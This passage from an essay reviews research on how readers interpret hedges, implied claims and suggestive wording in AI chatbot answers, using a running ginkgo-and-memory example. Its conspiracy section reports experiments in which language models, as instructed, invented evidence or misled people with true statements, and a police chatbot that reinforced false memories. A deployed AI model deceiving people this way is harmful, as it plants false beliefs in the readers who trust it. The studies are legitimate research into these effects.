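The diagram hardly changed agreement, but it reduced checking, even though people who saw it were less sure of their own answers than people with no indicator. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those with no indicator, and searched the web less often. One of them said the AI had already summarised the key information.

None of the indicators improved accuracy significantly. The researchers calculated and displayed the three kinds of uncertainty in different ways, so the results can't show whether the level of detail or the design made the difference. They also didn't try to select good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect how current models behave. More reliable scores might have helped more.

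Readers may also need help deciding what to do about a doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything that seemed uncertain in long AI answers. The participants marked single words, whole passages and contradictions between sentences, and sometimes couldn't tell whether they were uncertain. The researchers then built a system that ranks the doubtful points, explains each one and suggests a response. In a test with 18 people, the system made checking more efficient than a display of confidence cues did.

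### Do hedges send readers to the sources?

Hedges often appear next to citations, which may reassure readers even if nobody opens them. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot study of this combination with six people. Some answers opened with "I'm not sure", and some cited a source unrelated to the question. People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others.

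The hedge lowered the share of answers that people adopted from 63% to 57% with a matching source, and from 60% to 50% with an unrelated one. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, so the drops amount to four and six answers. The researchers present this two-answer difference as a sign that hedges protect people mainly against bad citations.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that people who did not open an unrelated source adopted the answer almost every time, but that people who did not open a matching source adopted it only about 62% of the time. They presumably couldn't tell which kind of source it was without opening it. The increase in checking is large enough to be worth testing properly, but six people are too few to establish it.

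In ordinary conversations, the link between hedges and checking looks much weaker. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "Are you sure?") or challenging it with a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer about 29% of the time.

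Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if 10 users checked for every 70 who accepted after other answers, 11 would check for every 70 who accepted after uncertain ones. The hedges may not have caused even this small difference. Chatbots may hedge more on hard or contested questions, where users would be more inclined to check the answer anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of the conversation and the length of the answer, but they couldn't adjust for how doubtful each claim was.

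The chat records may also miss most of the checking, since they don't show when someone reads a hedge and then opens a search engine. Within the chat, users often had little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

### By how much do readers discount?

Readers do not ignore hedges, but no experiment shows that they discount hedged claims by the right amount. Readers of hedged medical answers agreed with more than 70% of them, though only half were right. Marvin's players came closest to discounting correctly when his wording was reliable throughout, but they had feedback after every round.

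Being able to check answers seems to help readers discount wrong ones more than right ones, but it isn't always enough. The 5,151 people who judged a screenshot were asked only for their impressions, and low confidence lowered their ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. People who could search the web rejected more wrong answers than right ones after a hedge, even though the hedges were random. Readers who saw the shaded words or the diagram had links and a search panel, but they showed no such improvement.

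An AI that hedges mostly when it is wrong would help readers who never check its answers. The five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time hedged at those rates, in the first person, and each hedge lowered agreement by as much as Kim and colleagues estimated. Agreement would then fall by 0.25 × 0.084, or 0.021, for wrong answers (w) and by 0.11 × 0.030, or about 0.003, for right answers (r). On yes-or-no questions, users' accuracy would still fall by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the AI hedged every answer.

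Even if the same AI hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, users' accuracy would rise by only 0.8 points with first-person hedges and 1.5 with impersonal ones, although 10% of the AI's answers are wrong. Readers would still accept about half of the hedged wrong answers. They might respond more strongly once they learned that this AI's hedges were reliable, as Marvin's players did, but they would first have to find out when it had been wrong.

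## Do readers infer unstated meaning from an AI as they do from a person?

A reader can respond to "I'm not sure" just by understanding the words. To infer "ginkgo works" from "many people over 60 take it daily" in the way Grice described, she also has to assume that the speaker mentioned those people because they are relevant to her question. People readily make this assumption about one another and seldom notice it, but they may not make it about a program. Someone who thinks a chatbot only strings likely words together has no particular reason to wonder why it mentioned people over 60.

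### Can a chatbot imply anything?

Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's answer contains any implicature. Connolly sets out Grice's account of implicature as three conditions. When Barb tells Alan that she has to work, implying that she isn't going to the party, (1) Alan presumes that she is being cooperative, (2) he can keep presuming this only by supposing that she believes she isn't going, and (3) Barb believes that Alan can work this out.

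Connolly doubts that a chatbot can meet the third condition, because the way it picks its next word gives us no reason to credit it with beliefs, intentions or knowledge. If he is right, a chatbot that mentions people over 60 has implied nothing, even if many readers conclude that ginkgo works.

The same argument applies when a person speaks to a chatbot. Connolly told one that he was delighted when the credits of a long film started rolling, and it replied as if this were a negative opinion. But Grice's account also requires the hearer to have beliefs. If chatbots have none, Connolly didn't imply that he disliked the film, although he meant to convey it and got an appropriate response. This could be a reason to revise the definition of implicature.

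Connolly sketches several ways out without settling on one:

- Chatbots might do something that works like believing, even if it differs from human belief.
- Their sentences might be meaningless and the conversation an illusion. But then a novel that a person and a language model wrote in alternate chapters would switch between sense and nonsense without its readers noticing.
- Users might knowingly pretend. The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that they treat a chatbot's sentences as if somebody had meant them, while well aware that nobody did.
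- Chatbots might have "objectives", which the philosophers Green and Michel propose as a substitute for intentions because they don't require consciousness. As Connolly notes, this doesn't yet account for the speaker's belief about the hearer, which implicature needs.

Psychologists can study readers without settling this dispute, because the first two conditions concern what the hearer presumes and supposes. A hiker who sees three fallen sticks that form an arrow pointing left may turn left, even if the wind arranged them. Likewise, a reader can treat a chatbot as a cooperative speaker and draw a conclusion from its choice of words, whether or not it has beliefs. Experiments can test whether readers do this.

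### A guessing game with ChatGPT

Listeners adjust their inferences to the speaker. When two speakers in an experiment by Schuster and Degen (2020) used "might" and "probably" differently, people noticed and interpreted each speaker's words accordingly. *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024) tested whether people also adjust when the speaker is ChatGPT.

Forty native English speakers, recruited online, played a game with coloured shapes. In each round, they saw three objects and a one-word message that supposedly came from ChatGPT. They divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one ChatGPT meant. ChatGPT could supposedly send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle", so it could not say "square" or "blue".

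Suppose the objects are a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle, and a sender who cannot say "square" says "red". Both red objects fit, but a sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. A listener who considers that alternative will therefore favour the square.

In the eight rounds that required this reasoning, participants gave the intended object an average of 60.4 points, where 50 would be an even split between the two objects that fit. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the average was 70.8 when people thought another adult had sent the messages and 56.8 when they thought a four-year-old had. In rounds where only one object fit, the ChatGPT group gave it nearly all the points, so they understood the game and trusted ChatGPT to match a word to a shape.

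After the game, the researchers showed participants a similar puzzle from the sender's side and asked how ChatGPT would choose its message. Of the 40 participants, 25 described ChatGPT ruling out the ambiguous message. The researchers then explained this reasoning and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, and the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Yet most of those who answered 5 had given the intended object a low score in the game.

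### What the listener should make of "red"

The *Rational Speech Act* model makes the reasoning in this game exact. It treats interpretation as an inference about probabilities, in which the listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words for each possible meaning. For the message "red", it works as follows:

1. A literal listener divides her belief equally among the objects that fit the message. On hearing "red", she gives the square 0.50 and the circle 0.50. On hearing "circle", she gives the circle 1.
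2. An informative speaker chooses each message in proportion to how well it would guide that literal listener. If he means the red circle, "circle" scores 1 and "red" scores 0.50, so he says "red" with probability 0.50 ÷ (1 + 0.50), or one third. If he means the red square, he can only say "red", so he says it every time.
3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the message. If both objects were equally likely at the start, then:

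p(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

How much a listener infers depends on how they think the speaker chooses words. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to mean a red square or a red circle, can say only "red" or "circle", and says "red". If the listener thinks the speaker picks any true word at random, they expect to hear "red" every time for the square and half the time for the circle, so the probability that the speaker means the square is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. If the listener thinks the speaker always picks the clearest word, they expect to hear "circle" for the circle, so the probability of the square is 1.

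The listener may not know which kind of speaker she is dealing with. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025), which reports the experiments with adult and child senders, represents her uncertainty with λ, the probability that the speaker always picks the clearest message rather than picking at random. The speaker then says "red" of the circle with probability (1 − λ)/2, and a listener who hears "red" assigns the square a probability of 2 / (3 − λ), which is 0.80 when λ = 0.5.

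Under this model, even someone with the lowest opinion of ChatGPT should give the square 67 points, so the model doesn't explain the average of 60.4. Many participants may never have considered what else the sender could have said. Asked to explain an answer, 20 of the 40 in the ChatGPT group said they had guessed between the two objects that fitted, as did 16 of the 40 who thought an adult was sending the messages.

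If everyone who guessed gave 50 points, the remaining participants averaged about 71 for ChatGPT and 85 for the adult. Most of the ten-point gap would then come from weaker inferences by people who didn't guess. The calculation is rough because a few of those people gave unclear explanations or described some other strategy.

People also don't follow the model exactly. Mayn and colleagues mention a related experiment in which participants were told that the sender was a simple program that chose among true messages without any strategy. The participants split their points evenly, for a score of 50, although the model predicts 67. A score of 50 for ChatGPT could therefore also come from someone who thought about the sender, dismissed it as a simple program and got the probabilities wrong.

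### How strong is the evidence from the game?

The ChatGPT group took part separately from the other two, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to a human or an AI sender. The ChatGPT group also read an introduction to ChatGPT and saw the sender's task as text, because the version described to them could not process images. Using a statistical model, the researchers found a clear difference between ChatGPT and the adult sender, but the two averages differ by about 10 points, give or take 9.

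The comparison with the child is much weaker. The gap of 3.6 points could easily be due to chance when we compare the averages, and a larger experiment reversed it. In the first version's story, children had sent their messages to an alien, so some participants may have been thinking about aliens rather than children. For the larger experiment, Mayn and colleagues removed the alien and tested 80 people with each sender. The adult's average was 70.7, almost the same as before, but the child's was 62.2, higher than ChatGPT's.

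The contrast between a capable ChatGPT and an uncooperative one is also open to doubt. Participants who had missed the point of the puzzle got an explanation just before they rated ChatGPT's ability. They may have decided only then, and not during the game, that it could obviously manage that. Their high ratings would then be weak evidence of how they had interpreted its messages.

Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people may believe ChatGPT capable of choosing the best message but not expect it to do so. The reasoning takes effort, which people may be more willing to make for a fellow human. The researchers cite Peña and others (2023), who found that people describing objects took a human partner's view into account more than a computer's. The difference disappeared when the experimenters presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal. A chatbot that answers the user's own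 question may seem more like a collaborator than a sender of ready-made messages does.

Participants also had little experience with ChatGPT, rating their experience at 2.08 out of 5 on average. People who use a chatbot every day might expect more of it, or might have learned not to read much into its wording. Expectations of machines have changed before. Several older experiments found that people made allowances for a computer partner, whereas Loy and Demberg (2023) found that people left more of the adapting to their partner when it was a computer, especially a modern one, than when it was a person.

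### Alerts that leave something out

People did much better with an AI's incomplete messages in a later experiment, which shares an author with the ChatGPT study. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers and clicked any number that reached a critical level, with help from a voice assistant. For 58 participants, the assistant shortened an alert when they should be able to fill in the rest, saying "battery low" instead of "drone 3, battery low". The other 56 heard only full alerts.

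Participants with the first assistant found a correct number after 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. Measured from the start of the alert, they found it about half a second sooner with shortened alerts, because those took less time to say. Measured from the end of the alert, they took longer with shortened alerts, which suggests they were still working out what the assistant meant.

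The scoring was more lenient for shortened alerts. If two batteries were low, clicking either one counted as understanding "battery low". When the researchers counted each problem separately, participants caught 97.3% of the problems that full alerts named. They caught 88.8% when a shortened alert covered one problem, 82.4% when it covered two and 72.7% when it covered three. Participants still did well with shortened alerts, but leaving words out reduced their understanding more than the headline figures suggest.

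These participants had several advantages over those in the game with shapes. Before each scene, they received a briefing on some of the problems to expect, and they believed the assistant had received the same one. They watched a training video and did two practice rounds before completing 20 scenes. The stakes were imaginary, but a missed alert could mean missing a drone in trouble, whereas nothing in particular depended on choosing the red square. The researchers also presented the assistant as a partner in a joint mission.

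The most important difference is the kind of inference. In the Rational Speech Act model, a listener's belief in a meaning depends on two things:

p(meaning | words) ∝ p(words | meaning) × p(meaning)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The first factor is how likely the speaker was to choose those words for that meaning, and the second is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke. In the game with shapes, both red objects were equally likely beforehand, so only the speaker's choice of words could favour the square. The drone briefings changed the second factor.

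Suppose the briefing makes drone 3's battery four times as likely to fail as drone 2's, and no other battery is in question. Even a literal listener who hears "battery low" will then give drone 3 a probability of 0.80. She only needs to believe the alert is true, and doesn't have to consider why the assistant left out the drone's number or whether it is cooperative.

The first number participants clicked after a shortened alert was correct 92.7% of the time. Das and colleagues compare this with 29.0% for an imaginary listener who goes by the words alone, but participants could also see the battery readings on the screen. The briefing did help. Among the numbers an alert could refer to, the odds of getting the first click were 58% higher for one that the participant had expected to become critical, even after the researchers allowed for the displayed value. The experiment can't show how much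 of the success came from the briefing and how much from reading four numbers.

The study also had no group who thought a person was speaking. The results show that people can complete an AI's shortened messages under time pressure, but not whether they do so as readily as they would for a human colleague.

### From coloured shapes to suggestive prose

The ginkgo answer calls for both kinds of inference. The cautious inference from "may help" is that the evidence supports nothing stronger. This inference resembles the reasoning about "red" because it depends on the reader's view of the speaker.

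Suppose strong and weak evidence are equally likely, and a careful writer always uses "may" when the evidence is weak but only 20% of the time when it is strong. A reader who sees "may" should then put the probability that the evidence is weak at 1 / (1 + 0.20), or about 83%. If she thinks a chatbot writes "may" equally often whether the evidence is weak or strong, the probability stays at 50%.

The remark about people over 60 is closer to "battery low". A reader who believes that people don't keep taking useless pills can conclude from it that ginkgo works, without considering why the chatbot mentioned that group. If readers assume that an AI is less cooperative than a person, they might not draw the cautious inference from "may" but still take ginkgo's popularity as a sign that it works. This is conjecture, because neither experiment used sentences like these.

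Researchers call tasks like the one with shapes *reference games*. These tasks help isolate the listener's view of the speaker because the experimenter can keep the words, objects and available messages the same and change only who supposedly sent the message. General knowledge doesn't favour a red square over a red circle, and the experimenter knows which answer the reasoning supports. With ordinary prose, researchers would struggle to separate what a reader infers about the speaker from what she already believes about ginkgo.

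The games can't show how often readers draw such conclusions from a paragraph, because a chatbot has countless alternatives to "may help" and a reader can't compare them all. Participants were also explicitly told to work out what the sender meant. Someone asking a chatbot about her memory mainly wants to know whether ginkgo works, and may never consider what the chatbot meant.

People might also infer more from familiar language than they do in the game. Even when participants thought an adult had sent the messages, 16 of 40 guessed, although most adults easily understand "I have to work" as a refusal. Mayn and colleagues acknowledge that a language with no word for "square" is artificial, but argue that the game requires reasoning very similar to that behind ordinary implicatures. They propose a follow-up in which an adult and a child record sentences that say too little. The same test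 comparing an AI with a person would be closer to reading a chatbot's answers than the game with coloured shapes is.

### Holding a speaker to what it implies

A reader who draws a conclusion from what a speaker says may also hold the speaker responsible for it. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) reports an experiment on whether people do this with human speakers, which analysed 371 people's answers to 14 short stories. In one story, Robert wants to damage Ben, a married mayor, so he tells friends that he saw Ben "kissing a woman" in a hotel bar. Robert knows that the woman was Ben's wife.

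About half of the participants judged stories in which a speaker misleads someone without stating a falsehood. The rest judged versions with an outright lie or an honest statement. In ten of the 14 misleading stories, participants on average leaned towards agreeing that the speaker had lied. Outright lies got higher ratings for lying in every story.

The researchers also asked whether the speaker had "committed" himself to the implied claim. Participants agreed that Robert had (5.8 out of 7), though they mostly denied that his statement was factually false (2.1 out of 7). Across the stories, the more committed one group thought a speaker was, the more another group thought he had lied, with a correlation of 0.87.

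Participants clearly leaned against calling the speaker a liar in only one of the 14 stories, the one closest to a hedge. Saying that you "believe" something implies that you don't know it, and the story tested this kind of implication. It received the lowest commitment rating (3.5 out of 7). People may hold speakers less firmly to the uncertainty a hedge implies than to an implied fact. But participants also judged this speaker's behaviour the least harshly, so they may have thought the deception harmless.

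Wiegmann and colleagues argue that a speaker is most committed to an implicature when the words make no sense as an answer without it. Barb's "I have to work" doesn't address Alan's question unless it means that she isn't going. They contrast this with a doctor who tells a dying woman that he saw her son yesterday and he was fine, although he knows the son has since been killed. A doctor who knew nothing more could naturally give the same reply. The ginkgo answer is closer to the doctor's, because "some studies suggest" already responds to the question. By this argument, the answer commits the speaker only weakly to the claim that ginkgo works. US regulators take a stricter view, holding an advertiser as responsible for an implication as for a stated percentage.

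The experiment shares a weakness with the old advertising studies. Its question about commitment spelled out the implied claim, so participants didn't have to notice it themselves. Results also vary. In an earlier study by Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), 20 people judged 15 misleading statements and leaned towards calling only four of them lies.

All these speakers were human. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked 399 people to judge verbal deception by a person or a robot. They were about as willing to call the robot's false statement a lie as the person's, and they attributed an intention to deceive to the robot and blamed it much as they did the person. Ordinary people apparently don't share Connolly's reluctance to speak of a machine's intentions, at least when they judge one in a story. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) notes that there is little empirical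 work on robot deception, despite much argument about it.

Neither experiment tested a chatbot that misleads with true statements, since Kneer's robot stated a falsehood outright and the speakers in the misleading stories were people. Readers might judge such a chatbot more leniently than they judged Robert. In an experiment by Ip and Papafragou (2021), people trusted native speakers less when those speakers said too little, because they assumed the omission was deliberate. They were more forgiving of speakers who weren't fluent, presumably because they blamed limited command of the language. A reader who blames a chatbot's misleading answer on the limits of the technology might excuse it in the same way, even if she had already acted on it.

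## Do readers believe and remember what an AI answer only suggests?

A user who reads that many people over 60 take ginkgo daily may later recall that the chatbot said ginkgo works. To find out how often this happens, researchers could show one group of readers an asserted claim ("Ginkgo helps memory"), a second group a hedged one ("Ginkgo may help memory") and a third group an implied one ("Many people over 60 take ginkgo daily"). A fourth group would read an answer that describes ginkgo without suggesting any benefit, to show how many readers would report one just by guessing. A week later, everyone would report what the chatbot had said about ginkgo and memory, and how likely they thought it was that ginkgo helps.

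Nobody seems to have published this experiment with an AI's answers, though a version of it may exist in the marketing or memory literature. Researchers have compared hedged and unhedged AI answers, but they mostly asked people for their judgments at the time. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that readers gave lower estimates of an answer's accuracy when it opened with "I am not sure". *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people in a joint task accepted 59% of an AI's wrong contributions when it did not hedge them and 34% when it did. The advertising experiments compared asserted and implied claims, but did not use AI answers.

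None of the closest experiments fully addresses this question, because each one tests a different kind of unstated content, tests memory for something other than the AI's answer, or measures belief only immediately after reading.

### Leading questions from a police chatbot

The closest evidence comes from an eyewitness experiment that Loftus helped run fifty years after her work on car accidents. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a store. After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which presupposed something false. One referred to a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. Another mentioned "the robber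 with the tattoo", but none of the robbers had one.

Fifty people answered these questions on an online form. Another 50 got them from what they believed was an AI police chatbot, which went on to the next question without comment. A third group of 50 got them from a version of the chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and commented on their answers. The control group answered no questions at this stage.

After more Pac-Man, all four groups took a memory test. They rated, for example, whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 counted as a false memory. All but six people took the test again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported having seen.

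| Group | How people met the false details | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Not at all before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | Presupposed | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot without comments | Presupposed | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with comments | Presupposed, then often stated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled.

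Only the form and the chatbot without comments test how people treat a detail that is only suggested, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to back up the false details. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, that chatbot replied that there was "indeed" a camera where the robbers dropped off the car, and that the camera had probably filmed it. When one participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported having seen one.

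On the same day, people whom the chatbot questioned without commenting reported 16 percentage points more false details than the control group. The comments added about another 10 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Presupposition alone therefore seems to have produced more than half of the commenting chatbot's effect. However, answering any 25 questions might affect memory, so a better control group would have answered the same questions without the false details.

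A week later, the evidence for presupposition was much weaker. The control group's rate had nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test had asked them about a car and a tattoo too. The group that used the chatbot without comments was now only 8 points above the control group, and given the published standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 17 points. The form group's 9-point lead was not significant either. Only the group whose chatbot also stated the false details still differed reliably from the control group.

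The form and the chatbot without comments used identical questions, so comparing them also tests whether a presupposition has more effect when it comes from an AI. The chatbot's rate was 5 points higher on the same day, which could easily be chance. Chan and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram in which a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test misled them about as much as other humans did.

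The paper also reports that people in all three questioned groups were more confident in their false memories than the control group was, but the measure is hard to interpret. The researchers subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so every false memory should score at least 1. Yet the control group averaged 0.48, so the averages must include zeros for details people did not report. A group could therefore score higher just by having more false memories.

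This experiment applies most directly to presuppositions such as the one in "The benefits of ginkgo appear after six weeks". It applies less directly to the remark about people over 60, because a reader can accept it and still think ginkgo is useless. The witnesses also had to remember a robbery rather than what a chatbot wrote. They had reason to think the police knew more than they did, so a witness with a vague memory of the video might have leaned towards yes because the question implied it.

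### A rumour in the conversation

Several of the same researchers later tested people's memory of an article, which is closer to how people use chatbots. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the control group did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that each of the five groups had 36 people, the AI was GPT-4o, and the articles were about Thai elections, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. In the same session, participants took a memory test in which they judged whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Five of those points were misinformation.

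People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post, says they were 2.92 times as likely to form a false memory as people who had only read the article, but that figure needs checking against the paper. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. The paper's abstract describes it as an increase, while Hedrih says it was too small to rule out chance.

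The blog quotes one false detail from the chatbot, which mentioned "rumors" in a discussion of shoplifting that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked the reader about balancing security and privacy. Like "some studies suggest", this wording asserts very little, since it is true as long as somebody has spread such a rumour. People can discuss security and privacy while thinking the rumour is nonsense, although the blog says that a reader who starts to think about the question has already accepted the rumour. The question about the robbers' car was harder to answer without accepting what it implied.

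The researchers asked people what had been in the article, so their memory test can't show whether people came to believe the rumour or forgot that it was one. Someone who remembered the chatbot's words exactly but thought she had read them in the article would count as having a false memory. People could make the same mistake about a detail that the chatbot stated outright. To find out whether people remember "there are rumours that the grants are a pretext" as "the grants are a pretext", the researchers would have to ask them how definite the claim had been.

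The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about implication than the robbery experiment, although its conversations were more natural. It also had no delayed test. Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, so they may have sensed that the chatbot and the article didn't match.

### Conspiracy theories and true statements

Experiments on belief in conspiracy theories come closer to the ginkgo answer in another way, because they include an AI instructed to mislead people without saying anything false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model,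 typically for five to ten minutes, and rated it again immediately afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, it was instructed to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Free to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
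| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | 97% | 85% |

The instruction to be accurate made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. But the 4.6 points include conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. These made up 14.8% of the total, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in them. If x is the average rise in the other conversations, then:

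0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

This gives an x of about 7.8. When the model did argue for a theory under instructions to be accurate, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as when it could lie. It may have given up most often on theories with little true evidence for them, so the 7.8 points may not apply to those theories.

The model also made some false claims. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, and another AI system with web access rated 5.9% of them as false. If every claim was equally likely to be false, about half the conversations would have contained at least one false claim. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations, belief still rose by 5.1 points. This result is better evidence that true statements can mislead, but it comes from an unplanned analysis of only 94 conversations.

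Philosophers and psychologists use the term *paltering* for using true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues think the model paltered by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. The last method resembles the ginkgo answer.

However, the model may have stated the conclusion outright, since its task was to convince people that the theory was true and it was free to say so. The accuracy scores would not necessarily reveal this, because they covered concrete factual claims and excluded inferences. A sentence such as "All of this points to a cover-up" could have been left unscored. The experiment shows that a model can mislead people with mostly true evidence while arguing for a false conclusion, but not that people would have reached that conclusion by themselves. The researchers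 did record whether each checked claim asserted the theory or only supported it, so their data might help to show whether the model stated the conclusion or left people to infer it.

The comparison between the second and third experiments has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment. Those in the second were about ten years older on average, though age did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds. The researchers also treat all results from the third experiment as exploratory because they did not register it separately.

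No one knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, for ethical reasons, in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the second experiment, the correction left people slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start. But a false impression is harder to correct than a false claim, because a fact-checker may find no false sentence in a misleading answer.

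In the fourth experiment, newer models again had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. About 41% of Claude's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's. This gives no sign that models that make more false claims are more persuasive, but the evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

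### What happens to the hedge

None of these experiments shows whether people remember a hedge such as "may". The most relevant finding comes from a study of human speakers by Liu and Fox Tree (2012), which *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) summarises. People who heard a story were more likely to remember hedged details than unhedged ones, but less likely to repeat the hedged ones to someone else. The proposed explanation is that listeners engage more deeply with hedged information when they first hear it. In a 2023 study by Dahan, listeners asked more clarifying questions and gave more tentative replies when a speaker's description contained a hedge.

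Hedges do not always help people learn. Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001) found that children learned fewer new words from a speaker who hedged. Perhaps the children noticed the hedge and chose not to adopt a word the speaker seemed unsure of. An adult can remember a detail from a story without accepting it in the same way.

If Liu and Fox Tree's result carries over to chatbots, a user told "Ginkgo may help memory" should be more likely to remember the claim a week later than a user told "Ginkgo helps memory", but less likely to tell a friend about it. These are predictions, since the study involved human speakers and stories, and a user who asked about her own memory may pay close attention to either version.

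People may believe something and still hesitate to pass it on. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Claude and Grok each raised belief by more than 20 points, but the proportion of participants willing to publicly share a post supporting the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. If hedges similarly discourage readers from repeating a doubtful claim, they would limit how far it spreads even when they don't make the first reader doubt it.

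Remembering a hedged claim better could also do harm, because readers can remember the claim and forget the hedge. Suppose that after a week, 50 out of 100 readers remember the plain version and 60 out of 100 remember the hedged one. If half of those 60 have forgotten the "may", 30 readers remember an unhedged claim, compared with 50 if the chatbot had left out the hedge. If 90% have forgotten it, the number rises to 54. With these invented figures, the hedge backfires when more than about 83% (50 ÷ 60) of the readers who remember the claim have forgotten the hedge.

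No one knows how often readers forget the "may" in an AI's answer within a week, and the slogan experiments are little help because they mostly tested words like "helps".

### Forgetting where a claim came from

A user who remembers the claim about ginkgo but not where she read it can't take the chatbot's track record into account. Psychologists call the ability to link a claim to its origin *source memory*. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 experiments on it with 7,510 participants. Participants typically saw a series of people, each presented with a name, a photograph, two facts and two opinions. After a short delay, during which they answered a few questions about themselves, they took a memory test on who had said what.

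Participants matched opinions to the right person more accurately than facts. They were not consistently better at recognising the opinions themselves, and three experiments, apparently among the 13, found no recognition advantage. Mirny and Spiller argue that opinions are easier to place because they reveal more about the speaker. A listener learns something about a person's tastes from "Stockholm is more beautiful than Copenhagen", while anyone might say "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden". In two further tests, the researchers made facts more revealing or opinions less so, and the results supported this explanation.

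A hedged claim about ginkgo is not an opinion in this sense, because ginkgo either helps memory or doesn't. But a first-person hedge still reveals more about the speaker than an impersonal hedge or a plain statement does. If the explanation is right, readers should be best at remembering a week later that the claim came from the chatbot if it used the first-person hedge.

They need not remember the claim itself any better, though Liu and Fox Tree's result predicts that they will. An experiment with plain, first-person and impersonal versions of an AI's answer could test both predictions. The prediction about source memory depends on whether readers treat a chatbot as a speaker worth learning about. Someone who thinks "I'm not sure" is just a phrase the program produces may learn no more about the chatbot from it than from the plain version. The original experiments presented all the sources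 as people, and the delay lasted minutes at most.

Readers can also confuse an AI's contribution with their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remembered which ideas they had produced with an AI's help. They correctly identified an idea's source 92% of the time when they had worked without AI throughout, but only 38% of the time when they had come up with the idea with AI and then developed it without AI.

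This confusion could be a particular problem with implied claims, because the reader draws the conclusion herself. A user who reads that many people over 60 take ginkgo, and concludes that it must work, may remember this a week later as her own judgment. She would then have no reason to ask how reliable the chatbot was. This too is a prediction, since drawing a conclusion from one sentence takes less effort than developing an idea, and people may keep better track of where a claim came from when they haven't worked on it.

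## Are the conditions of the older experiments present in a chatbot conversation?

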